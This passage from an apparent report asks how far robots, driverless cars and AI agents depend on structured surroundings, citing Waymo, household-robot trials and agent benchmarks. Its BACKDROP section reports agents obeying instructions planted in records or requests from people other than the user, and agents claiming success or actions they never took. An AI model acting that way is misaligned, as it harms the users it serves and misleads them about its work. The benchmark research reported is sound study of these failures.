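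By contrast, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that markets and bureaucracies have nothing that deserves to be called intention, and that people regularly mistake them for agents. The disagreement is partly about words, because Cristianini and colleagues infer a system's goal from the net effect of its behaviour and do not require it to have intentions.

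A more practical difficulty is that the human parts may be temporary. Cristianini and colleagues observe that when a delivery driver's whole contribution passes through an app, a mechanism could replace the driver without affecting the rest of the system. An image model could likewise replace the players of the ESP game if it can supply the labels. The claim that the intelligence lies in the interaction describes how a system works now, but it doesn't settle whether the system needs people.

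### Large models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argue that large models belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number that buyers can use without knowing those facts. In their view, a language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing into something people can question and rearrange. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, it draws on letters written by thousands of earlier applicants.

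This is close to the dependence claim, with libraries and the web as the structured environment. Farrell and colleagues add that cultural technologies work only because people can do things for themselves, such as observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do these things, but in 2025 they judged that existing systems were very far from doing so. Shalizi compares language models to library card catalogues. In his view, the models provide "stored and accumulated intellect" but not creative intelligence.

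The literary scholar Ted Underwood sympathises with this view but draws a different conclusion from it. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, he cites the linguist Christopher Manning's observation that people are not orders of magnitude more intelligent than bonobos and owe their much greater power to language. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argues that most human intelligence lies in civilisation. If culture explains so much of what people can do, a model's reliance on culture is a poor reason to deny that the model is intelligent.

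The comparison with a catalogue is harder to apply to recent mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No library contained that proof. It drew on definitions and theorems that people had built up over centuries, as did every earlier attempt by a human mathematician.

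In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede respond that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their argument is about what mathematics is for. Even if they are right, the model did more than pass on what others had written. The result is weaker evidence about whether machines can invent goals, since people had chosen the problem long before.

Evans has kept the term "cultural and social technology" for models, but *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) also calls the model "a new actor" in the culture that it measures. The paper acknowledges a tension between using models to predict culture and treating them as a force that changes it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is always social, citing findings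 that advanced models reason more accurately by internally simulating exchanges among several agents. If so, a model may carry some of the benefits of a society with it, much as Otto carries his notebook.

### Dividing the credit

How much of a machine's success is due to its environment has no single answer, even when everyone agrees that both the machine and its surroundings matter. The invented success rates below show why.

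| | Unstructured surroundings | Structured surroundings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old machine | 5% | 60% |
| New machine | 50% | 95% |

Replacing the old machine and structuring its surroundings raises success from 5% to 95%, a gain of 90 percentage points. If the surroundings change first, they add 55 points and the new machine adds 35. If the machine changes first, each change adds 45 points. The surroundings therefore account for either 61% or 50% of the gain, depending on the order.

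The two improvements overlap. Separately they would add 55 and 45 points, but together they add only 90, not 100. Provided that neither improvement causes new failures, at least ten of every hundred tasks must be failures that either could have fixed alone, and whichever improvement comes first gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders gives the environment 50 points and the machine 40. Economists use such a rule, the Shapley value, to share out joint gains. It is a reasonable convention for dividing money, but it does not establish a fact about causes.

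When two things need each other, as a train and its rails do, the one added second appears to contribute everything. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar point in 1974 about genes and environment. If two people each lay bricks, counting each person's bricks shows how much of the wall they built. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each built.

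The comparison also depends on how the change is measured. In the table, structure adds 55 percentage points to the old machine's success rate and 45 to the new one's, so the new machine seems less dependent. But structure cuts the old machine's failure rate from 95% to 40%, a little more than half, and the new machine's from 50% to 5%, or nine tenths. By that measure, the new machine gains more from structure. A report that gives only the change, and not the success rates, can support either conclusion.

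A more useful test is to keep the machine the same, vary its surroundings and report how well it does in each. People can take the same test, since Clark and Chalmers expect a person's competence to drop when an external support disappears, just as it would after losing part of the brain. Comparing people and machines under the same change would show which lose more. The test should include surroundings that are orderly but unfamiliar, to separate the effect of disorder from that of novelty. It should also measure performance again after some time, because Hutchins's crew would have looked far less capable in the first minutes after the gyrocompass failed than they did later.

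## How do robots and driverless cars fare outside structured environments?

Two of Scaruffi's predictions about driverless cars are specific enough to check. In 2018 he wrote that roads would need devices "that tell the car what to do at every point in time", and that no computer would drive in Lagos or Tehran until the streets there were as orderly as California's. By late 2026 the first prediction had failed, while the second had not failed but had not been seriously tested.

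### Driverless cars on ordinary streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. The cars share ordinary streets with everyone else and sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lasers. They obey the same signs and signals as human drivers, with no guiding devices in the road.

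The speed of Waymo's expansion also counts against the prediction. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That would hardly be possible if workers had to refit the roads first.

Before Waymo opens an area, it prepares by making a detailed digital map of the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The map settles many questions in advance, as rails do, but it does not physically prevent anything, so the car still has to notice a parked lorry or a child in the road. The service also operates only within a boundary that the company chooses. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates, which range from more than 1,200 cars over more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco to a few dozen cars over 155 square kilometres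 in Denver. By Scaruffi's standard of "anytime, anywhere", these cars are still driverless but not self-driving.

He was closer to the truth in expecting people to rearrange refuelling to suit the cars. Waymo's electric cars return to company depots, where people look after them.

The order in which Waymo opened its routes in Dallas is a problem for the idea that structure decides what is easy for a computer. Scaruffi thought a motorway relatively easy because it has marked lanes and orderly traffic. But Waymo began carrying passengers in Dallas in February 2026, before it was ready to test driverless cars on the city's freeways. In August, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described those tests as the last step before it could offer freeway routes to the public. Speed is a likely reason, since a car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop on a city street without much harm, but stopping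 on a freeway may kill someone. The harm a mistake could do seems to matter here at least as much as the disorder of the surroundings.

No driverless taxi service operates in Lagos or Tehran. This only weakly supports Scaruffi, because companies have other reasons to stay away. American sanctions keep Waymo out of Iran, and a driver in Lagos earns so little that replacing one saves much less than it would in San Francisco. China provides a partial test, because scooters and bicycles crowd many of its streets. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025. But those crowded streets also have signals, lane markings and traffic police, so success there does not show what would happen in Lagos.

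### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out hundreds of traffic signals, as eWeek reported in *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars had not changed, but part of the structured environment they relied on had failed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars froze mid-ride across the city, and videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

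The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but they sometimes also request confirmation that their choice is safe. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion.

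This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Staff then receive 100 requests an hour, which two people can handle. If a power cut makes every car need help once every ten minutes, staff receive 6,000 requests an hour and the company needs 100 people. The earlier calculation about bus rules assumed that rules fail independently, but a power cut breaks the same rule at every junction at once, so enough staff for ordinary days can be far too few.

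A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate problem.

It is hard to judge how badly the cars did. Waymo did not say how many crossings went wrong, so the figure of 7,000 is not a success rate. People also had trouble. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Without knowing how often human drivers blocked the same junctions, one cannot say whether the signal failure affected them or the cars more, though human drivers did not have to wait for an answer from an overloaded office.

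Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet's software with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. Waymo said the confirmation checks were a precaution from its early days that it was now adapting to a larger fleet.

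All these remedies changed the machine or the organisation behind it, not the streets. To that extent, the episode counts against the view that such a car needs a more orderly road to work. However, engineers devised the remedies after the event, whereas the sailors Hutchins observed reorganised their work while their ship was still moving.

### The tomato and the harvester

In a well-known case from farming, people took the opposite approach and changed the crop to suit the machine. In the 1940s, workers picked California's canning tomatoes by hand. The fruit was soft, and it ripened unevenly, so pickers had to go through a field several times to choose what was ripe.

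Coby Lorenzen, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, designed a tomato harvester that cut down the whole plant and shook off all the fruit, ripe or not, so it could harvest each field only once. His colleague Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, developed a tomato to suit the machine. The fruit ripened at about the same time, came off the vine easily and was tough enough to survive the shaking. Growers began using the machine and the new tomato together in the early 1960s, and by the end of the decade machines were harvesting nearly all of California's canning tomatoes.

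Hanna's tomato made most of the picker's judgement unnecessary because nearly all the fruit was ripe at harvest. Workers still rode on the early harvesters to throw out green and damaged tomatoes. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes the new varieties as less tasty. Taste matters much less in ketchup than in a salad, and people still pick most American fresh-market tomatoes by hand.

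The harvester fits the strongest form of the dependence claim about as well as any machine could, because it would have crushed the older tomatoes however its controls were adjusted. Changing the environment to suit a machine only works, though, if people are willing to accept the changes. They accepted a tougher tomato in a tin, but they are less likely to replace their furniture, crockery and bedding so that a robot can tidy up.

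### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where they stay in one building and people decide beforehand what the objects will be and where they will go. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), this is why robots with little ability to adapt can succeed there. The carts in Autor's warehouse example are such robots, and they would be useless without their level floor and matching racks.

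Physical Intelligence, an American company, designed its π0.5 model to work in homes it had never encountered. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, and produces movements for a two-armed robot on wheels. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested it in three real homes absent from its training data. The robot had to put things in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, and each result was an average over ten attempts. It did well at these tasks in all three homes. However, the scoring was generous, since a robot that moved half the dishes got about half marks. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes hid the spill it had to wipe, and it could get stuck opening and closing the same drawer.

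Another experiment helps separate the effect of disorder from the effect of novelty. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same. They tested these versions in mock homes, alongside a comparison model that had also trained on data from those homes. All the models faced the same clutter, so the gap between each version and the comparison model measured the effect of being somewhere new. Versions trained on more locations generally did better, and with 104 locations the gap had almost disappeared.

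In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the model's examples came from sources other than those homes, such as other kinds of robot and the web. In a test with kinds of object that were missing from the robot data, π0.5 put 94% of them where they belonged. The figure fell to 74% when the model was trained without the web data, and to 31% without data from stationary robots in other homes.

Its successor, π0.7, could also attempt new tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that success rates were often above 90% on tasks that the model had trained on, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They add that, with so much training data, it is hard to establish what is unfamiliar to the model. One new task was to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that the robot did part of the job after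 a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company later searched the training data and found two episodes in which a robot had closed an air fryer.

Ai and colleagues also tested how people and the model adapt to the same unfamiliar robot. Ten experienced operators who had folded shirts by remote control with a small robot tried it for the first time with a larger, heavier one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which had no examples of that robot folding laundry, succeeded 80% of the time. The comparison is fair as a test of adapting to new equipment, although steering a pair of heavy mechanical arms is a poor measure of what people can do with their own hands.

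The largest test in homes came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it tested robots running a model called Helix 2.5 on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) gives the robots' total as 237 successes in 420 trials. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single intervention by a person for safety counted as a failure.

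However, Figure ran the test itself and chose the tasks. 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, explains that the model had already trained on all three tasks in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. Rented homes are also built for people, with flat floors, standard beds and wide enough doors, which helps a machine with roughly a person's shape.

### New places and new tasks

Results were much worse when the tasks were also new. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on several kinds of robot at 124 real sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Staff at each site made up tasks using whatever was at hand, and the systems got no practice at them. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% on those they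 rated hardest.

Three of the eight were general-purpose AI models not built for robots. Two of these, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made more progress on average than the specialised robot models they were paired with. Training on text and pictures can evidently make up for some lack of practice with objects, but not enough for the models to finish most jobs.

Results were much better in a second test, in which Nguyen and colleagues gave each specialised model 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people at the test site with the same robot. π0.5 then completed 84% of attempts on one robot and 93.6% on another. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between 13% and 93.6% is not an exact measure of how much the demonstrations helped. The second test also took place at real sites. People had prepared the models for the tasks, which is different from making the sites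 orderly.

Robots sometimes failed even in familiar surroundings. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks in any attempt, even with 100 demonstrations of each. On another robot, one model nearly closed a laptop lid in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Closing a laptop on a table is a very orderly task, but the model often failed in the last few centimetres of movement.

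Making sandwiches has also proved harder for robots than Scaruffi expected. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), a set of tests on real robots, π0.5 put shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts but never made a vegetarian sandwich. Its average success rate across all tasks was 43.7%, or 17.7% when a single version of the model had to handle every task. By April 2026, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich about as well as a model trained specially to do it. Because the sandwich was different and the developer ran its own test, comparing the two results does not show how much the robots improved.

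Businesses still adapt these models to each job. The service that Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lets customers upload data from their own robots and train the model further on it. One company that packs orders with the models told Physical Intelligence that newer versions meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Like Waymo, it keeps people available for the cases its machines cannot handle.

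### How much of the dependence claim survives

The strongest version of the claim, that machines fail without a structured environment, holds for the tomato harvester and the warehouse cart. It is false of robots that make beds in homes nobody prepared for them, even though they fail nearly half the time. Scaruffi's prediction about guiding devices in the road was also wrong. The claim may still be true of today's driverless cars in Lagos.

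Recent evidence counts against Scaruffi's claim that machines have improved over time because of better environments, not better AI. In Figure's comparison, both models faced the same homes with the same hardware and task data, and only their earlier training differed. That difference raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. Waymo also didn't need San Francisco to make its traffic more orderly first. Scaruffi's explanation is often a good one for the machines of the 1960s, but it does not explain why household robots improved between 2025 and 2026.

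The evidence from robots and driverless cars supports the weakest version of the claim, that structure makes tasks easier, and a slightly stronger one about reliability. The machines that succeed more than 90% of the time mostly do so on tasks that people have demonstrated to them, and Waymo's cars have maps and remote help. In each case people have done a great deal of work in advance, but that work increasingly goes into training the machine rather than preparing the place where it operates.

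## How much of an AI agent's skill survives outside structured tasks?

The benchmarks that measure AI agents are very orderly, even though agents work on computers and don't need level floors or lane markings. They usually give the agent a clear goal, every record it needs and permission to act. Office workers seldom have all of that. A colleague's email may contradict their instructions, or a payment page may crash before it shows whether the payment went through.

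*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) uses BACKDROP, a benchmark that changes only a task's surroundings, to test how much agents rely on this order.

### The same task in less helpful surroundings

BACKDROP builds on AppWorld, an older benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including ones for email, text messages and payments. Agents operate the apps through software commands, and a program then checks the apps' records for the right changes. Lia and Dipta made 3,678 variants from 618 AppWorld tasks. Each task has one version with no hazards, up to four with a single hazard each, and one with all the hazards that suit the task. The user's instruction and the correct result are the same in every version, so an agent that passes the version without hazards and fails another has probably failed because of the hazards.

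The four hazards are ordinary. In the first, someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a friend who emails to suggest a different password from the one the user has chosen. In the second, a record contains instructions for whoever reads it to do something unrelated. The third is a request to change something in an app that has nothing to do with the task. The fourth is an error message that does not show whether an action went through, so an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. Lia and Dipta checked that the agent always had enough information to refuse the requests, and that an agent that did nothing would fail every variant.

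Across 16 models, the mean pass rate fell from 69.5% on the clean versions to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the best clean score, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Extra attempts did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 sol, an OpenAI model, passed 92.5% of the clean tasks on an average attempt, but with all the hazards present it solved only 44% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

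### Strong and weak models

Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lose the most, which is true in percentage points. The five models with the best clean scores lost 46.7 points on average, and the five with the worst lost 24.5. But the weakest five passed only 44% of the clean tasks, so they could not have lost 46.7 points.

Claude Fable 5.1 lost more points than the average model (40.6 against 38.2) but kept a larger share of its clean pass rate (58% against 45%). The five strongest models together kept about 50%, and the five weakest about 44%. Strong models can lose more points when their surroundings become less helpful because they start with higher pass rates, but they still perform far better than weak models afterwards.

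Lia and Dipta also give a more direct measure. They take the tasks a model solved in the clean version and report the share it also solved with all the hazards. Fable's share is 57% and the average is 51%, which makes Fable's advantage look smaller. But the measure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, and thirteen of the models had four attempts at each task while Fable had one, so the comparison probably understates how well Fable held up.

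The table shows Lia and Dipta's pass rates for five of the models. The last column is the pass rate with all the hazards divided by the clean pass rate.

| Model | No hazards | Unclear error only | Another person's request only | All hazards | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96.2% | 45.6% | 56.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 76.7% | 24.9% | 27.5% | 30% |
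| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 91.0% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 22.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 39.8% | 27.6% | 34.7% | 25.5% | 64% |
| Mean of all 16 | 69.5% | 56.6% | 37.7% | 31.3% | 45% |

Models with nearly the same clean score can differ widely in how much of it they keep in less helpful surroundings. GPT-6 Astra kept 80% of its pass rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 30%, a much wider gap than the one between strong and weak models as groups. Something other than general ability must account for this, perhaps how each developer trains its models to treat instructions. Gemini had the slightly higher clean score, so a buyer who compared the two on that basis would pick it, and in the less helpful surroundings would get an agent that succeeds well under half as often as GPT-6 Astra.

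### Unclear errors and other people's requests

The unclear error hardly affected the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 lost less than half a point and GPT-6 Astra lost nothing, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 58.6% to 38.3%. Such an error is the kind of unreliability that Scaruffi's traveller met on the poor country's bus, where nothing could be taken for granted. AI has improved enough that the strongest agents barely need surroundings in which every action either works or visibly fails.

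Requests from other people were the most damaging hazard. With them, a model lost on average 42.2% of the passes it had in the clean version, compared with 9.7% for unrelated instructions planted in a record. Agents obeyed other people's requests 46.2% of the time when the requests reached them, and planted instructions 19.5% of the time. They went along with other people about as often when the request involved money or passwords as when it involved an action that was easy to undo.

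Researchers have worked on planted instructions for years, because criminals can use them to hijack an agent. Developers may have taught their models to distrust such text without teaching them that even a genuine friend of the user has no right to change what the user asked for. Better agents are also more likely to encounter bad advice, because they read more of the material available to them. Gemini 3.8 Flash came across the other person's request in up to 98% of runs.

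This part of the test has a weakness. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, so that it would encounter the hazards. An agent could reasonably take this to mean that the messages contain something it should act on. A human assistant might make the same mistake. No people took the test, so BACKDROP measures how much agents' performance drops when their surroundings change, but not whether people's would drop less. The wording and placement of a hazard also matter. Agents lost 3.6% of their clean passes when the planted instructions were in an email and 24.3% when they were in a text message.

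Agents have shown the same weakness with real customers. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving them discounts, it sold some goods for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. That model was much weaker than Claude Fable 5.1, so the loss is poor evidence about what agents can earn now. But besides its trouble with stock and arithmetic, the agent tended to please whoever was talking to it, even though the shop's customers and its owner wanted different things.

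The hazards also made agents' reports less reliable. Lia and Dipta flagged runs in which the agent claimed success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it had never taken. These rose from 27.4% of runs in the clean versions to 61.4% with all the hazards. If an agent sets the wrong password and reports success, the user may not find out until the next login, whereas everyone behind a Waymo car that froze at a San Francisco junction knew it had failed.

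Together, the four hazards lowered the average model's score by 38.2 points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects, largely because they often spoil the same tasks. Some models scored higher with all four hazards than with another person's request alone, including Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about ten points higher. A suspicious message may make an agent more wary of the other hazards, although Lia and Dipta did not test this explanation.

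### Messy tasks

METR looked for a similar effect in 2025 by comparing different tasks. In its original study of time horizons, it gave most of its tasks a messiness score, with one point for each of 16 features that separate real work from tidy tests. These include mistakes the agent cannot undo, limited resources, surroundings that change during the work and unclear standards of success. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Any conclusion the study supports about tasks in the messier half of the scale is therefore an extrapolation.

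Longer tasks might also be messier, so METR compared each task's success rate with the rate its length alone would predict. The messier the task, the further agents fell short of the prediction. METR still gives this shortfall as one reason an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. But when METR split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, agents improved at about the same rate in both.

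Equal rates of improvement on tidy and messy tasks matter a great deal for the dependence claim, because they mean that mess delays agents' progress without stopping it. Suppose that an agent's time horizon is eight hours on tidy tasks and one hour on messy ones, and that both double every four months. Progress on messy tasks is then three doublings, or one year, behind progress on tidy ones, and it will still be one year behind in five years' time. Agents would always do better in tidy surroundings, but the delay would stay the same. If the horizon for messy tasks doubled more slowly, the delay would grow every year.

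Agents performed worse on less orderly tasks in both METR's study and BACKDROP. METR's comparison is weaker because its messy tasks may be harder for other reasons, but it covers many kinds of mess, while BACKDROP covers only four. Only METR's study tracked the loss over time, and it ended with models from early 2025.

### Automatic and human scoring

Benchmarks also simplify the standard of success. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a software team also wants code that its members can read, test and maintain. In 2025, METR compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of attempts. Human reviewers then judged the code's overall quality and found that the projects could have accepted none of the code they reviewed without changes. It often lacked tests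 or documentation, or ignored the project's style.

The two kinds of scoring gave different results because the automatic score left out part of the job, much as the form left out part of Kaufman's work as a paediatrician. The surroundings were the same under both, so how the agent copes with disorder can't explain the difference. None of the code was ready to use, but a developer who gets a working program without documentation still has less left to do than one who gets nothing.

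The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The best agent at the time did 2.5% of them well enough for a reasonable client to accept. Many of the projects involved video, architecture or three-dimensional design, and a typical one had taken a freelancer more than a working day. The agents' failures may therefore reflect unfamiliar media and long tasks as much as any lack of structure. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is now mainly useful as a baseline.

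### Tasks without quick feedback

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228 and found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had times from people who had actually done them, and the rest had estimates. The change in tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

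In November 2026 METR published a larger update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true value of a 20-hour horizon would be about 9 hours or 46. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler says the available data could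 not rule out.

METR's researchers added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design could pass METR's bar without being worth using.

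Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness but are a poor guide to how long it will last. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update contains few tasks of this kind, and quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

When a model assesses a philosophical argument, the text stays fixed and nobody interferes, but there is no quick and reliable way to tell whether the answer is right. Such a check is also a kind of structure, since people have to arrange it, and a machine could depend on it even while coping well with chaotic inboxes and failing software. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but warned that progress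 may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that checking is a matter of degree, since even slow feedback can be useful, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He accepts that models may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. METR's evaluation-design task fits his view fairly well, because the models were worse than the staff wanted but clearly better than a year before. But one task scored by a few people cannot establish a general rate of improvement.

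### Everyday work at AI companies

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on real work from the company's own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam's estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

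Naam inferred the longer figures from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability; METR did not measure them directly. He acknowledges criticism that this index may not be the best one. At one doubling every 3.6 months, even a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, would close in roughly 18 months, and a 41-fold gap in about 19 months. These delays are close to the "couple of years" that Todd suggests, although he and Naam draw nearly opposite conclusions.

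They disagree mainly about whether the gap is growing. Naam says that OpenAI's horizon for internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, agents' performance on everyday work will fall further behind their performance on tests. But four months at one company is a short record, and METR had found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks over several years.

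An 80% standard can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose an agent's chance of completing a task is 1/(1 + t/10), where t is the number of hours the task takes a person. The agent then completes half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours. Now suppose 19% of real requests fail regardless of length, perhaps because a file is missing or the employee has not said what they want. The chance becomes 0.81/(1 + t/10). The 50% horizon drops from 10 hours to 6.2, but the 80% horizon drops from two and a half hours to seven and a half minutes.

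In this invented example, the agent's 80% horizon is only a twentieth as long as before, even though the agent is just as good at long tasks that can be done at all. The very short horizons at OpenAI and Google may therefore be partly due to a modest share of requests that fail regardless of length. If a competent employee would have found the missing file or asked what was wanted, these failures show that the agent's skill depends on people preparing its tasks. If nobody could have done what was asked, the failures are not evidence of anything about the agent. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis.

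### Work inside organisations

Finding a missing file may be most of the job. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) separate technical difficulty from organisational difficulty in *Harder Than the Task*. A task is technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has a clear objective, all the information and the authority to act. It is organisationally difficult if the person first has to get those things from other people or other parts of the work.

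Their example is an employee in a human resources department who must work out the official start dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial once the facts are known, but they are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may disagree, some information may be confidential, and a deadline makes it important whom to ask first. By contrast, an engineering problem with a complete specification may be extremely hard technically but involve no organisational difficulty. Designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard in both ways.

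Most benchmarks remove organisational difficulty before the agent starts. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks for six organisational features: interdependent activities, scattered information, limits on who may decide, time constraints, conflicting interests and conditions that change during the work. Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) were described as including any of them.

Even those 118 tended to cover the features only in simple forms. They usually represented limits on authority as a written policy, often represented scattered information as several documents to reconcile, and rarely included colleagues. In BACKDROP, the limit on authority is harder to see because the agent has to work out that the user's friend cannot overrule the user. The large losses there suggest that a benchmark with a written policy could miss the problem.

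Barres and colleagues counted what benchmarks contain. They did not test whether agents can do organisational work, so their count does not show that agents would fail at it. Two of the four researchers also work for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts to train and test their models, so they have a commercial reason to call for new benchmarks. These will not be easy to build, because researchers often use language models to play an agent's colleagues, and nobody yet knows how closely these models resemble real people.

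People need this kind of background knowledge too. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. In its 2025 study, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. The contractors were skilled programmers, but they had not had time to learn the codebase. An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier work is in a similar position, and some of its apparent lack of ability may disappear once it can remember that work.

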